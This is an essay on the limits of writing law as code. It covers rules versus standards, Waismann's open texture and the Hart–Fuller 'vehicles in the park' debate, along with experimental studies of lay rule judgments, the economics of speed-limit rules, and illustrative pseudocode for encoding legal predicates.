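# Rules, standards and open texture as limits on writing law as code

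## Rules, standards, open texture and what it means to encode a law

Law as code is the practice of writing legal norms as computer programs, so that a machine can work out what the law requires of a particular person on particular facts. Governments already run parts of their tax and benefits law this way. How far the practice can go depends largely on how lawmakers have written the norm. Some norms depend on a number or a date, while others require someone to judge whether conduct was reasonable or a person's character good. Legal theorists call the first kind rules and the second kind standards. Even a norm with a number uses ordinary words, which may eventually have to cover a case that nobody had in mind, a problem known in philosophy as open texture.

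### Rules and standards

Suppose a country wants to give the vote only to people with enough judgment to use it. It can set a voting age of 18, or it can allow anyone to vote who is "mature enough to vote". The voting age is a rule. Lawmakers fix its content before anyone tries to vote, and applying it mostly means checking the voter's date of birth. The maturity test is a standard, because its content stays largely unsettled until an official decides whether a particular person meets it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether the law gets its content before or after people act.

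Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, looks instead at what the official has to do. At one extreme, a directive requires him to respond in a fixed way whenever every item on a list of easily recognised facts is present. A standard refers directly to one of the law's aims, such as fairness or due care, so the judge must find the facts and then assess them against that aim. Kennedy treats the distinction as a matter of degree. Lawyers disagree about which words are factual enough to make a rule, and their views change over time. For example, one antitrust writer thought "competition" gave precise answers, while another thought it was only a standard.

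A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. If the voting age exists to keep immature people from voting, it is over-inclusive when it excludes a mature sixteen-year-old and under-inclusive when it lets an immature forty-year-old vote. Kennedy makes the same point about the old age of majority, 21, supposing that the law denies legal capacity to the young because they lack free will. The cut-off denies capacity to some people who have free will and grants it to some who lack it. He concludes that such a rule, measured against its purpose, requires officials to act arbitrarily rather than merely allowing them to.

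Lawmakers accept this because they expect the alternative to be worse. A registrar applying a maturity test could turn away people whose politics he disliked, and it would be hard to prove. Citizens also could not be sure before election day that they had a vote. According to Kennedy, legal writers have long agreed that rules have two virtues, which are that they restrain officials and give everyone else certainty. Whether these virtues are worth the misfits is partly a question of cost, which economists have worked out for examples such as speed limits.

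A law can set separate ages for voting, drinking, driving, marrying and signing contracts. Kennedy grants that narrower rules like these fit their purposes better, but they also raise more questions about which rule governs a case. For example, a seventeen-year-old who leases a car might fall under the driving age or the contracting age. So a law can become less certain as it becomes more detailed, even though each of its rules is exact.

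How detailed a law is does not determine whether it is a rule or a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from whether the lawmaker supplies that detail in advance or a court supplies it later. A forty-page tax schedule can be entirely a rule, while "drive carefully" is a two-word standard. The distinction matters to a programmer because computers handle long and complicated laws well, but handle a law badly when some of its content has yet to be supplied.

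Most norms combine rules and standards. A typical provision, invented here, might say that a person who files a tax return after 31 January must pay a penalty of £100 unless they had a reasonable excuse. The date and the sum are exact, but the exception is a standard. Because the exception can defeat the rule, you can't tell from the filing date alone whether a late filer owes the penalty. Over the years, tribunals will rule on particular excuses, for example by accepting a stay in hospital or rejecting forgetfulness. Kennedy describes this as the usual way in which a standard produces small rules of its own, though he adds that such rulings are so closely tied to their facts that they may bind later courts very little.

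### Open texture

The voting age of 18 is nearly immune to these problems. The remaining difficulty comes from an argument that had nothing to do with law. Friedrich Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who held that a statement has meaning only if observation can in principle verify it. He spoke against that doctrine at a symposium on 14 July 1945, and the resulting paper, *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted 1968), introduced what he called in German the porosity of concepts. William Kneale, a fellow speaker, suggested the English name "open texture" (Thornton 2023, *Closing In on Open Texture*).

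Waismann's main example is a cat. Someone says there is a cat next door, and a second person goes to check, sees the animal, strokes it and hears it purr. Suppose it then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Is it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a new species? Looking harder at the animal will not settle this, and neither will studying how people have used the word "cat", because they never used it with such a creature in mind. Waismann tells similar stories about a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation, and about a friend across the room who vanishes when one goes to shake his hand and reappears a moment later.

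Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define open texture in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A predicate, meaning a condition that is true or false of a thing, has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the world settle whether the predicate applies. No such object has to exist today.

A better definition cannot eliminate open texture. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, sets out Waismann's reasoning in two steps. We cannot completely verify a statement because we cannot completely define its words, and we cannot completely define the words because we can never finish describing the things they stand for. We could always add another detail about a cat, for example, and any such detail might matter. People who define "gold" distinguish it from the other metals they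 know of, which is enough for their needs, and leave open the cases that have not occurred to them. A further clause would close one of those gaps, but the words in it would have open texture too.

Waismann exempted mathematics from open texture. Once someone has given the sides and angles of a triangle, no later discovery can make it doubtful whether the figure is a triangle. Testing whether a number is 18 or more therefore has no open texture, but if the number is a living person's age, establishing it is an empirical matter, where open texture can arise.

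Open texture arises in real cases as well as in imagined ones about giant cats. Shapiro and Roberts quote a dictionary entry by the philosopher Simon Blackburn on the word "mother". Setting adoption and step-parents aside, speakers could long assume that the woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the child and the woman who reared it were the same person. Reproductive medicine made it possible for them to be three people, and there is no point in asking which of them the word had meant all along. A statute that gave some right to "the mother" could therefore become unclear without being amended. According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can decide the new case, let the word take on more than one meaning, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". In law, a court or a legislature makes that decision, and someone then has to rewrite any software that relied on the old word.

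Open texture is easy to confuse with vagueness. A word is vague if it has borderline cases now. The standard example is "heap", and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* sets out the puzzle. If ten thousand grains make a heap, and adding or removing one grain never changes whether a collection is a heap, then someone could remove grains one at a time until a single grain was left and still have a heap, which is plainly false. The remedy is to stipulate a more precise meaning. Shapiro and Roberts offer the rule that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. A legislature does the same when it replaces "mature" with an age of 18, or "home" with "domicile" and a statutory definition.

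Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, which he described as something like the possibility of vagueness. Ogleznev adds that this possibility is no more a kind of vagueness than the possibility of error is a kind of error. For example, a voting age of 18 is vague if the statute doesn't say whether someone born on 29 February reaches it on 28 February or 1 March in a year without a leap day. One more sentence in the statute would settle that permanently. The rule's open texture would show in a case no one had foreseen, such as a woman whom doctors revive after twenty years in suspended animation, with the body and memories of a girl of fifteen. Parliament could legislate for her too once it had thought of her, but it could not legislate for every case it has not thought of.

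Philosophers have objected to parts of this. Scientists now define gold by its atomic number, and on one popular view words such as "gold" pick out whatever natural kind science discovers, so their boundaries were always sharp. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics. The objection probably matters little for law, since statutes mostly use words like "house", "employer" and "resident", and Shapiro and Roberts find open texture intuitively plausible for words for man-made things. Another complaint, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, is that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge.

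That separation is worth having whatever one thinks of Waismann. Kendrick, in *The Dynamics of Open Texture*, illustrates it with the remark that the physicist Richard Feynman is tall. Said to someone who has never seen him, it gives information about his height. To someone who can see him perfectly well and wants to know whom people around here call tall, it gives information about the word. A clerk with a late tax return may be in doubt in either way. Perhaps he has lost the envelope and does not know when the taxpayer posted it. Or he has the envelope, with a clear postmark of 31 January, and does not know whether posting counts as filing. More evidence would cure only his doubt about the date. (H. L. A. Hart took the phrase "open texture" into legal philosophy in 1961, in a sense that Thornton argues is not Waismann's.)

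### Encoding a provision

The late-filing provision goes into a program almost as it stands:

```
IF   filed_after_31_January(return)
AND  NOT reasonable_excuse(person)
THEN penalty = £100
```

The words IF, AND, NOT and THEN are its logical structure. They fix how the answer depends on the conditions without any reference to tax. The two conditions, "filed after 31 January" and "reasonable excuse", are the predicates. The third part, the classification of facts, is not in the code. Somebody has to decide whether the predicates are true of a particular envelope and a particular story about a sick child.

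A programmer can get the structure wrong, because statutes are sometimes ambiguous about what "unless" attaches to. Once he has it right, the machine will execute it without a slip for millions of returns. It can even carry doubt through the calculation correctly, if each predicate may take a third value, "undecided":

| | Excuse: yes | Excuse: no | Excuse: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late: yes** | no penalty | £100 | undecided |
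| **Late: no** | no penalty | no penalty | no penalty |
| **Late: undecided** | no penalty | undecided | undecided |

The table also shows that a doubt does not always matter. If the return was on time, nobody needs to ask about the excuse.

None of this affects the classification. The program compares two dates, but a person or another system supplies the filing date, perhaps after deciding that a blank form does not count as a return. Human judgment plays a clearer part in assessing the excuse. A clerk reads a letter, considers it and ticks a box, and the program converts the tick into £100 or nothing, so its output is right only as often as the clerk is. Someone who saw only the screen might think the computer had applied the whole provision, without seeing that the clerk had made the judgment.

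In this report, an encoding of a norm is faithful if the program gives the legally settled answer where there is one, marks the cases where there is none, and needs no input that already contains the judgment the norm calls for. This is a working definition for comparing the cases that follow, which need a stricter test than whether a program reproduces the text of a law.

The demand for settled answers rules out a program that replies "undecided" to every question, which would never mislead anyone but would be useless. If the program did not also have to mark unsettled questions, it could return a definite yes or no where the law has no settled answer. For example, a program for deciding parentage, with a single field for "mother", would have kept naming one woman after egg donation had split the role between the genetic and the birth mother, and whoever designed the form would have made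 the choice.

The test bans inputs that contain the judgment because, without the ban, any norm could pass. A program for the maturity standard could consist of the line "if the person is mature enough to vote, then the person may vote." If a wise official supplies the input, and enters "undecided" when the law leaves the matter open, this program gives every settled answer and marks every open case, but it encodes nothing because the official makes the judgment. A date of birth is different because a clerk can copy it from a certificate without judging the voter's maturity. Many inputs fall between a date and a verdict, and Kennedy's remark that lawyers disagree about which words count as factual applies to them too, so this part of the test will not always give a clear result.

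A programmer may be tempted to test whether someone is at least 18 instead of whether they are mature. Age is then a measurable proxy for maturity. The program no longer needs anyone to judge maturity, but it wrongly refuses a sixteen-year-old whom any sensible official would have admitted under the standard. This substitution changes the law as much as if a legislature had made it openly and by vote, though the programmer perhaps doesn't notice.

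Marking the open cases is the condition that no program can meet completely in advance, for the reason Waismann gave. A programmer can list the doubtful cases he knows about, but not the one nobody foresaw. When that case arrives, a field that accepts only yes or no will force the clerk to give an answer anyway. The best remedy available is probably the modest one of letting the person who enters the facts reply that the question does not fit, and having the program stop there.

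## No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the *Harvard Law Review* published the best-known argument about how far a rule's words can settle how it applies, an exchange between H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Fuller, who taught law at Harvard, replied with the example of a truck. Most of their debate was about whether law and morality are separate, at a time when the crimes Nazi officials had committed in the name of law were a recent memory. The few pages about the park matter to programmers because anyone who encodes the rule will need a predicate `vehicle(x)`, and Hart and Fuller disagreed about whether anyone can apply such a predicate without knowing what the rule is for.

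### Hart's core and penumbra

Hart was a legal positivist, who treated what the law is and what it ought to be as separate questions. He defended this position in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) against several opponents, among them the American legal realists of the 1930s. The realists had studied how courts decide cases and found much less logical deduction than traditional accounts described. Some of them claimed that rules do not control decisions at all. Karl Llewellyn wrote in 1930 that what officials do about disputes is the law itself, though in a later edition he called those words unhappy.

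Hart thought the realists had noticed something true and exaggerated it. The park rule plainly forbids an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He argued that a general word such as "vehicle" must have standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate. These instances form the word's core of settled meaning. The core has a penumbra of debatable cases, which grows with new inventions. Debatable cases share some features with the standard instances but lack others or have extra ones. A bicycle, for example, carries a person on wheels, as a car does, but has no engine.

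In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) says Hart complained that many realists had generalised from difficult appeals. Nobody goes to court over whether a family car is a vehicle, so the law reports contain few such easy cases. Schauer thinks the complaint is unfair to Llewellyn, who knew that his sample was skewed. Llewellyn said that litigated cases are to the mass of disputes what sleeping sickness is to normal life.

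Deduction cannot decide a case in the penumbra, because the dispute is over one of the premises. A rule that no vehicle may enter the park excludes a toy car only if the toy car counts as a vehicle. Hart remarks that the toy car does not come already classified, so someone has to decide whether it counts and take responsibility for the consequences.

He also describes a bad way of deciding, which looks very much like careless programming. A judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out three of its features, and treats them as necessary and sufficient in every context:

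```
vehicle(x) IF  normally_used_on_land(x)
           AND can_carry_a_person(x)
           AND self_propelled(x)
```

On this definition an electric toy car is a vehicle, while a bicycle and an aeroplane are not. Critics used to accuse such judges of an excess of logic. Hart replies that logic only tells you what follows once you have given a word a meaning, and this judge went wrong in choosing the meaning. (The aeroplane comes from a real case of 1931, about a federal statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly got the park example from it.)

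In the penumbra, judges have discretion because the existing law leaves more than one answer open. Hart says that a sound choice serves some social aim, so it depends on a view of what the law ought to be. He denies that this makes law inseparable from morality, because "ought" need not be a moral word. A poisoner whose victim has survived may say that he ought to have given her a second dose. A Nazi court that chose whichever sentence would best terrify the public was deciding intelligently, but for an evil purpose.

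Hart refuses to say that the aims guiding these choices already belong to the rule, so that a judge discovers the answer rather than making it. He gives two reasons. Lawyers can describe everything judges do in less mysterious terms, and talking this way would suggest that every legal question is like the debatable ones, always open to revision in the light of policy. For Hart, "there must first be lines" before there can be borderlines. Sebok (1999), in *Finding Wittgenstein at the Core of the Rule of Recognition*, points out that this was an odd view to attribute to the realists, who traced decisions to psychology, economics and commercial custom, and doubted that the source was ever in the law alone. Fuller did think that judges draw answers out of the law, and Sebok concludes that Hart was mostly arguing with him.

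Hart returned to the park in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism". He argues that a large society has to govern mainly through general rules, because nobody could give each person separate directions. The people who write those rules do not know all the situations that will arise, and their own aims are partly unsettled. Suppose a council wanted a quiet park and was thinking of cars and buses. It never considered how much quiet it would give up so that children could ride electric toy cars, because it did not have toy cars in mind. When a child turns up with one, somebody must weigh quiet against the children's enjoyment for the first time, and that decision makes the council's aim more definite.

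This is also why Hart thought some openness desirable. If the council adopted a rigid definition, it would be deciding about toy cars before it knew what was at stake. Brian Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), takes this to be Hart's main point. Waismann had been concerned with words that fail in extreme cases. Bix reads Hart as arguing from policy, rather than from the nature of language, that rules should be applied in a way that leaves judges some discretion. If Bix is right, the council would have a reason to leave the toy car for later even if it could define "vehicle" perfectly.

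In the same book, Hart also wrote that legal rules are always subject to exceptions that no one can list in advance, as if each rule ended with "unless" and a blank space. Such rules are called defeasible. This claim goes further than open texture, because a rule may need an exception even where everyone agrees on what its words mean.

### Fuller's truck

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) disputes Hart's account of the easy cases. He supposes that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think the memorial is an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. It is not obvious whether the truck falls within the core or the penumbra of the rule. A truck seems as standard a vehicle as a car, yet it would be strange to think that the rule was made to keep out war memorials.

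For Fuller, a car is an easy case because the rule might exist to keep the park quiet or to save people on foot from injury, and a noisy car defeats either purpose. A park keeper can therefore turn the car away without asking which purpose the council had. Fuller argues that the keeper still relies on purpose, though he may think he is only applying the word "vehicle". For instance, he knows that the difference between a Ford and a Cadillac does not matter because he sees roughly what the rule is for.

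Fuller also objects to reading rules one word at a time. Courts usually have to interpret a sentence, a paragraph or a whole page of a statute, and a paragraph has no standard instance that stays the same in every context. He says that if a statute seems to have a core that people can apply without asking about its exact purpose, this is because the statute would cover those cases however one described its purpose.

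His second example is a statute that punishes sleeping in a railway station with a five-dollar fine. The police bring two men before a judge. One was a passenger who had fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would have been unfaithful to the law, and he plainly expects the answer no. He suggests reading "sleep" in this statute as something like stretching out on a bench or floor to spend the night.

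### What the truck does and does not show

Schauer thinks Fuller found a real problem but explained it badly. The truck is a slightly poor example because the memorial may not count as a vehicle, and if it doesn't, the words of the rule don't cover it and there is no conflict with good sense. Some people would say that a vehicle must be able to move, and one dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of conveyance. A tank welded solid and coated in bronze is perhaps no longer a vehicle, but a working truck without its keys probably still is, since people speak of disabled vehicles.

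The sleeping passenger's case can't be avoided in this way, because sleep is a physiological state and he was asleep. Real cases can be just as stark. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether a man who had killed his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court held that a statute against obstructing the mail did not cover an officer who had arrested a mail carrier.

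*Kirby* also answers Fuller's complaint about single words. The statute spoke of wilfully obstructing or retarding the passage of the mail, and its meaning is fairly clear even though no single word determines it. Hart could accept that meaning belongs mainly to sentences, because he needed only some clear applications for the language of a rule, in units of any size.

Schauer's more serious criticism is that the truck example supports Fuller's argument only if the rule's language has a clear application. If the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought that the rule against vehicles prohibited it, and Fuller would have had no example. The truck is a puzzle because English speakers understand that a truck is a vehicle without knowing anything about this park. Schauer adds that without such shared meanings, nobody could understand a sentence they had not heard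 before. A lawyer from the United States can follow much of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency at first reading while knowing nothing about the subject.

So the truck shows that a rule can give a bad result even when its words are clear. Schauer distinguishes this problem from unclear wording by separating legal from linguistic open texture. If a statute protected cats, Waismann's gigantic cat would make the law uncertain because it would be unclear whether the word "cat" applied. In the sleeping passenger's case, the word clearly applies, and the doubt is about whether the law should follow it.

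What a judge ought to do then depends on the judge's job, which legal systems can define differently. Fuller held that applying law, properly so called, always involves looking to a reasonable purpose. Hart's remarks about "unless" come close to the same view, and Schauer attributes them to the habits of a common lawyer, who treats a foolish result as an occasion to change the rule. Schauer thinks both men were wrong to treat this as a necessary feature of law. A legal system may tolerate some bad results rather than trust judges, bureaucrats or police officers to rewrite rules whenever they think they know better. Schauer (2011) argues more generally, in *On the Open Texture of Law*, that the words of a law may have open texture because all such words do, but that any further openness, including the defeasibility of its rules, belongs to certain rules in certain legal systems and is not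 part of the nature of law.

American courts have sometimes decided cases this way. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required people to file a document "prior to December 31". Congress had fairly obviously meant to include the last day of the year, but the Supreme Court enforced the statute as written. A program that compared two dates would have produced the same result. Schauer also cites numerous cases in which courts let people inherit from someone whose death they bore some responsibility for.

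I don't think these cases settle the matter alone.

Schauer's claim requires only that a legal system could deny its judges the power to make exceptions, and such a system is easy to describe. A defender of Hart could say that the court in *Locke* may have had this power and only declined to use it, but that would not refute the claim. Someone who replied that a system without the power would not really be law would be offering a definition of law. Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system could use purpose or intention, as well as language, to draw the line between core and penumbra. His remaining disagreement with Fuller was over whether every legal system must use purpose or intention in this way.

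### Encoding vehicle(x)

If Hart is right, a programmer can write the core into the predicate and flag everything else:

```
vehicle(x) = true       if x is a car, bus, truck or motorcycle
           = false      if x is a pedestrian, a dog or a flower bed
           = undecided  otherwise
```

A gate with this program would deal with most arrivals itself and call the park keeper when an electric scooter arrives. It needs only simple inputs, since a camera or a clerk can identify a bus without any judgment about parks. The programmer has to decide which cases are settled enough to go on the lists, and the boundary between core and penumbra is itself fuzzy. A cautious programmer can list fewer things, but the gate will then call the keeper more often.

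The memorial truck is on the first list, so the gate refuses it without a flag. Fuller would say that this is the wrong answer to an easy question, and that the program needs a further condition:

```
prohibited(x) IF vehicle(x) AND defeats_purpose(x)
```

Somebody must now say what the purpose is and whether each object defeats it. If the purpose is quiet, a silent electric car may enter, but if it is safety, the car may not. If the park keeper decides whether an object defeats the purpose, the encoding is not faithful, because the judgment is in the input rather than the code. The programmer could use speed as a proxy and prohibit only moving vehicles, but that would admit a row of parked delivery vans as well as the memorial.

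The table applies three versions to the same objects. The last column assumes that the rule exists only to protect people on foot.

| | Three-feature definition | Core lists, rest flagged | Purpose: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Family car driving in** | prohibited | prohibited | prohibited |
| **Child's electric toy car** | prohibited | flagged | probably allowed |
| **Bicycle** | allowed | flagged | depends on how people ride |
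| **Aeroplane landing** | allowed | flagged | prohibited |
| **Memorial truck** | prohibited | prohibited | allowed |

The program could instead treat the rule as defeasible, applying it by default and withdrawing the conclusion when given facts that establish an exception. From "this is a truck", it would conclude that the gate should stay shut, then withdraw that conclusion if given the further fact that the truck is a memorial. Ordinary deductive logic does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added.

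Programs handle exceptions well when someone has listed them. Hart's "unless" leaves the list open, so the programmer has to choose what the program does when no exception has been recorded. The program can assume that there is none, which turns a defeasible rule into a strict one. It can consult a person about every truck, which defeats the point of automating the gate. Or it can refuse entry provisionally and let the driver appeal, which is probably the best of the three, though whoever hears the appeal must then apply the part of the law that the program left out. This difficulty does not arise in a legal system that allows only listed exceptions. The programmer therefore needs to know whether the courts allow unlisted exceptions to rules of this kind, which the meaning of "vehicle" does not settle.

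### Experiments on text and purpose

The disagreement is partly about what people actually do. Fuller thought he was describing how judges and lawyers reason, and Schauer suspects that Hart would have given plain language a larger role. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) tested this in four studies of volunteers, most of them Brazilian.

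The first had 272 participants, of whom 227 reported no legal training. They read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after a customer's dog had run about, jumped and barked. The story gave both the text of the rule, no dogs, and its purpose, to spare other customers a nuisance. Each participant then judged four of eight incidents. Among those who judged each incident, 97% said a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 96% said so when the dog wore a realistic pig costume. Only 7% said a goldfish broke the rule, while 48% said a guide dog did.

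Participants also rated each creature or object on seven-point scales. They were more likely to find a violation when they gave it higher ratings for being a dog (an odds ratio of 1.57, where 1 means no relation) or for bothering customers (1.30). Merely looking like a dog had no clear effect. Both text (Hart's factor) and purpose (Fuller's) therefore seemed to matter, text somewhat more. However, the study covered only one rule and relied on participants' own ratings of text and purpose.

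In their second study, Struchiner and colleagues gave 200 volunteers stories about four rules, which concerned shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. They varied whether the person in each story broke the rule's wording and whether the person defeated its purpose. A ban on shoes meant to keep the floor clean is over-inclusive when it covers a guest in brand-new shoes, who does no harm, and under-inclusive when it misses a guest with muddy bare feet, who dirties the floor. The estimated probability that a participant would find a violation was 0.62 in over-inclusive cases and 0.22 in under-inclusive ones. Participants with legal training showed the same pattern. Fuller's theory, as the experimenters understood it, predicted the reverse.

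The third study had a different result. It used 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message to his phone under a law against sending text messages while driving. Each of the 175 volunteers judged only one of three things: whether the person had broken the rule, whether he had done what its text describes, or whether he deserved moral blame. Across the cases, average judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with blame (r = 0.61) as with text (r = 0.55). But the cases were now borderline, where Hart expected purpose to matter anyway, and participants also no longer considered text and purpose side by side.

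The fourth study used clear cases again, with 364 participants, to distinguish between these explanations. Some participants judged only whether the person had broken the rule. Others also answered a question about the text, a question about blame, or both. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more agreement that the person broke the rule.

| | Breaks the wording harmlessly | Defeats the purpose within the wording |
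|---|---|---|
| **No question about blame** | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| **Question about blame as well** | 4.58 | 3.45 |

When participants were not asked about blame, they judged more spontaneously and treated the two kinds of case alike. When they were asked, they became more analytic and sided with the text. The extra question about the text had no comparable effect. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who can express their moral view separately stop expressing it in their answer about the rule. They leave open whether purpose is part of the ordinary concept of a rule, or whether the concept is purely textual and moral feeling interferes when people apply it.

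These results support Fuller less than they may seem to. Even the spontaneous judges did not put purpose above text, and both of their averages were below the midpoint of 4, so they leaned against finding a violation in either kind of case. Nearly all of the change came from the harmless breaches. If someone used a survey to decide what a program should count as a violation, the resulting program would also depend on whether the questionnaire mentioned blame.

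*On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation* (Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2023) tested how a rule's purpose affects which objects its wording covers. The study showed 200 people in the United States twelve rules, each with twelve pictured objects. One rule banned electronic devices from a theatre. Some participants saw only the rule, while others learned that the managers were worried about light, noise or pirate recordings. People picked out a flashlight most often when the worry was light. They picked out a portable stereo less often then than when the worry was noise. The rate for a tablet computer hardly changed, and almost nobody chose a candle, although a candle gives off light.

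Waldon and colleagues describe this with a formula that a programmer could use. An object falls under the noun if its score reaches some threshold, and the score is

score(x) = γ × category(x) + (1 − γ) × goal(x)

Here category(x) is how far people consider x an electronic device when they aren't considering a rule, and goal(x) is how far it has the feature that worries the managers. The weight γ would be 1 if purpose made no difference, but the best estimate from the data was 0.758. With invented values, a flashlight with 0.5 for category and 1 for goal (light) would score 0.62, while a candle with 0.05 and 0.9 would score 0.26. So purpose can bring a borderline object under the rule, but the candle would still fall well outside it.

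Taking account of purpose improved the model's fit only slightly (its correlation with the observed choices rose from 0.896 to 0.919), because choices about most objects barely changed from one condition to another. This is close to what Hart would expect. The stereo supports Fuller, since the stated purpose affected choices about it even though it was a clear member of the category. The formula also works only after someone has specified the purpose for the program and rated every object against it.

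In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023) studied the park rule by asking participants to choose between two possible vehicles at a time. The researchers combined the choices into a score for each object. One group picked the better example of a vehicle, another the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, and a third the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influenced judgments of violation. Comparing pairs gives a finer ranking than yes-or-no answers and shows how far people agree. But a ranking has no cut-off, so it could place a bicycle below a motorcycle without settling whether either may enter.

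### What lay judgments can show about law

Surveys are good evidence of how the people subject to a rule will understand it, which matters because rules mostly guide behaviour outside court. In Schauer's example, a driver with his family and a picnic in his pickup truck sees the sign at the gate and turns round. If most drivers read the sign as the council does, it works without a judge. The experiments also count against Fuller's claim that nobody ever finds a violation without considering the rule's purpose, if he meant it as a description of ordinary thinking.

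These studies cannot establish what the law is. A court's decision binds people even when a majority would have decided otherwise, and whether judges may depart from the text depends on the powers their legal system gives them. Fuller could add that he was explaining what makes a system of rules deserve to be called law, and a poll cannot refute that explanation. The studies also have narrower limits. Struchiner and colleagues worked in Portuguese, in a country whose courts do not follow the common law, and several of their rules were for households or restaurants. Their last two studies used blame as a proxy for purpose, but an action can defeat a rule's purpose without being blameworthy. An ambulance that crosses the park may endanger people on foot, which the rule exists to prevent, yet its driver deserves no blame.

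Researchers disagree about how to find out what a word ordinarily means. Sytsma notes in *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence* that some experimental work on law has moved from large collections of text towards questionnaires, while some experimental philosophers have been urging the opposite move.

A programmer might still use a survey to find the cases to flag, assuming that people will disagree about anything in the penumbra. He would have to ask whether someone had broken the rule, not just whether a word in it applied. If he asked whether a guide dog is a dog, everyone would presumably say yes, and he would count the case as settled. But the volunteers divided almost evenly when asked whether the guide dog's owner had broken the rule.

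## Speed limits and the cost of rules and standards

Economists compare rules and standards by asking who decides the debatable cases, when and how often. A council can decide them once, in the rule, before the park opens, or it can pay a park keeper to consider every scooter that arrives. Economists often use speed limits as an example. Montana relied on a "reasonable" daytime speed, with no number, from December 1995 until its Supreme Court struck the law down in December 1998, and the state then went back to a numerical limit.

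### Who pays to give a law its content

The economic argument goes back to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) and Colin Diver's work of 1983. Both examined how the choice between rules and standards affects legal costs and how people behave. Kaplow credits both works with several of the points in his 1992 analysis, on which later writers have built.

A legislature that writes a rule has to work out in advance which conduct to forbid. Korobkin (2000) points out in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* that a legislature setting a speed limit must consider what should happen to someone who drives at 75 mph on a dry day, at the same speed in bad weather, at a higher speed on a dry day, and so on. A legislature that requires a "reasonable" speed can skip most of this, leaving drivers and the courts that try them to work out how fast is reasonable. Korobkin describes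 the public costs of rules as front-loaded and those of standards as back-loaded.

The number of cases matters because the legislature has to work out a rule's content only once, while courts applying a standard may have to assess the same facts again and again. Rules also keep some disputes out of court, since two sides who expect the same verdict have little reason to pay for a trial. Kaplow argues that when people can find out more cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content courts settle only after people have acted.

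A legislature also has to decide how much detail it wants, and Kaplow's separation of detail from timing shows that this is another choice with its own costs. Speed law can combine them in any way:

| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Content supplied before the drive (rule)** | 65 mph on every road | a table of limits by road, weather and weight of vehicle |
| **Content supplied after the drive (standard)** | an officer asks only whether the car was going much faster than the rest of the traffic | a court hears evidence about brakes, gradients and sight lines |

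Kaplow argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a rule can fit the facts better than a standard. A standard lets a judge consider anything, but no judge has unlimited time, and the parties to an ordinary negligence case with little money at stake do not commission a series of expert studies. A tax code, by contrast, makes many more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what a taxpayer ought to pay.

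Detailed rules can be worthwhile even when most people never learn them. Kaplow's example is a complicated set of rules about which routes lorries may use to carry hazardous substances. Most drivers ignore these rules because they never carry such loads. The few who regularly do, and whose conduct therefore matters, study the rules carefully. High compliance costs may only mean that many people have good reason to find out what the law requires.

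For Kaplow, when a law gets its content depends on what people know before they act, not on how the law is worded. Suppose a statute bans the release of "hazardous" substances without listing any. If everyone knows that the courts will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the statute works almost exactly as if it listed them. Kaplow therefore treats it as close to a rule, although a lawyer looking only at the text would call it a standard.

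### A break-even example

Suppose a legislature is choosing between a rule and a standard for some kind of conduct (all figures are invented). Writing the rule costs $2,000,000 more than enacting the standard. Under the rule, people spend $40 less on legal advice for each act because a lawyer can look up the answer. Courts adjudicate 1% of acts, and each case costs $6,000 less under the rule because the court only has to find the facts. This is an average saving of $60 per act. The rule therefore saves $100 per act in total and recovers its extra cost after 20,000 acts.

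In symbols, let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, a the saving on advice per act, q the share of acts that courts adjudicate, and e the saving per case. The rule is cheaper once the number of acts, n, is large enough that

n × (a + q × e) > F

Nobody consults a lawyer before driving to work, and far fewer than 1% of journeys lead to a court case, so a speed limit must save much less than $100 per journey. Even if it saved only one cent, it would pay for itself after 200 million journeys, which is not many for a state's traffic over the life of a statute.

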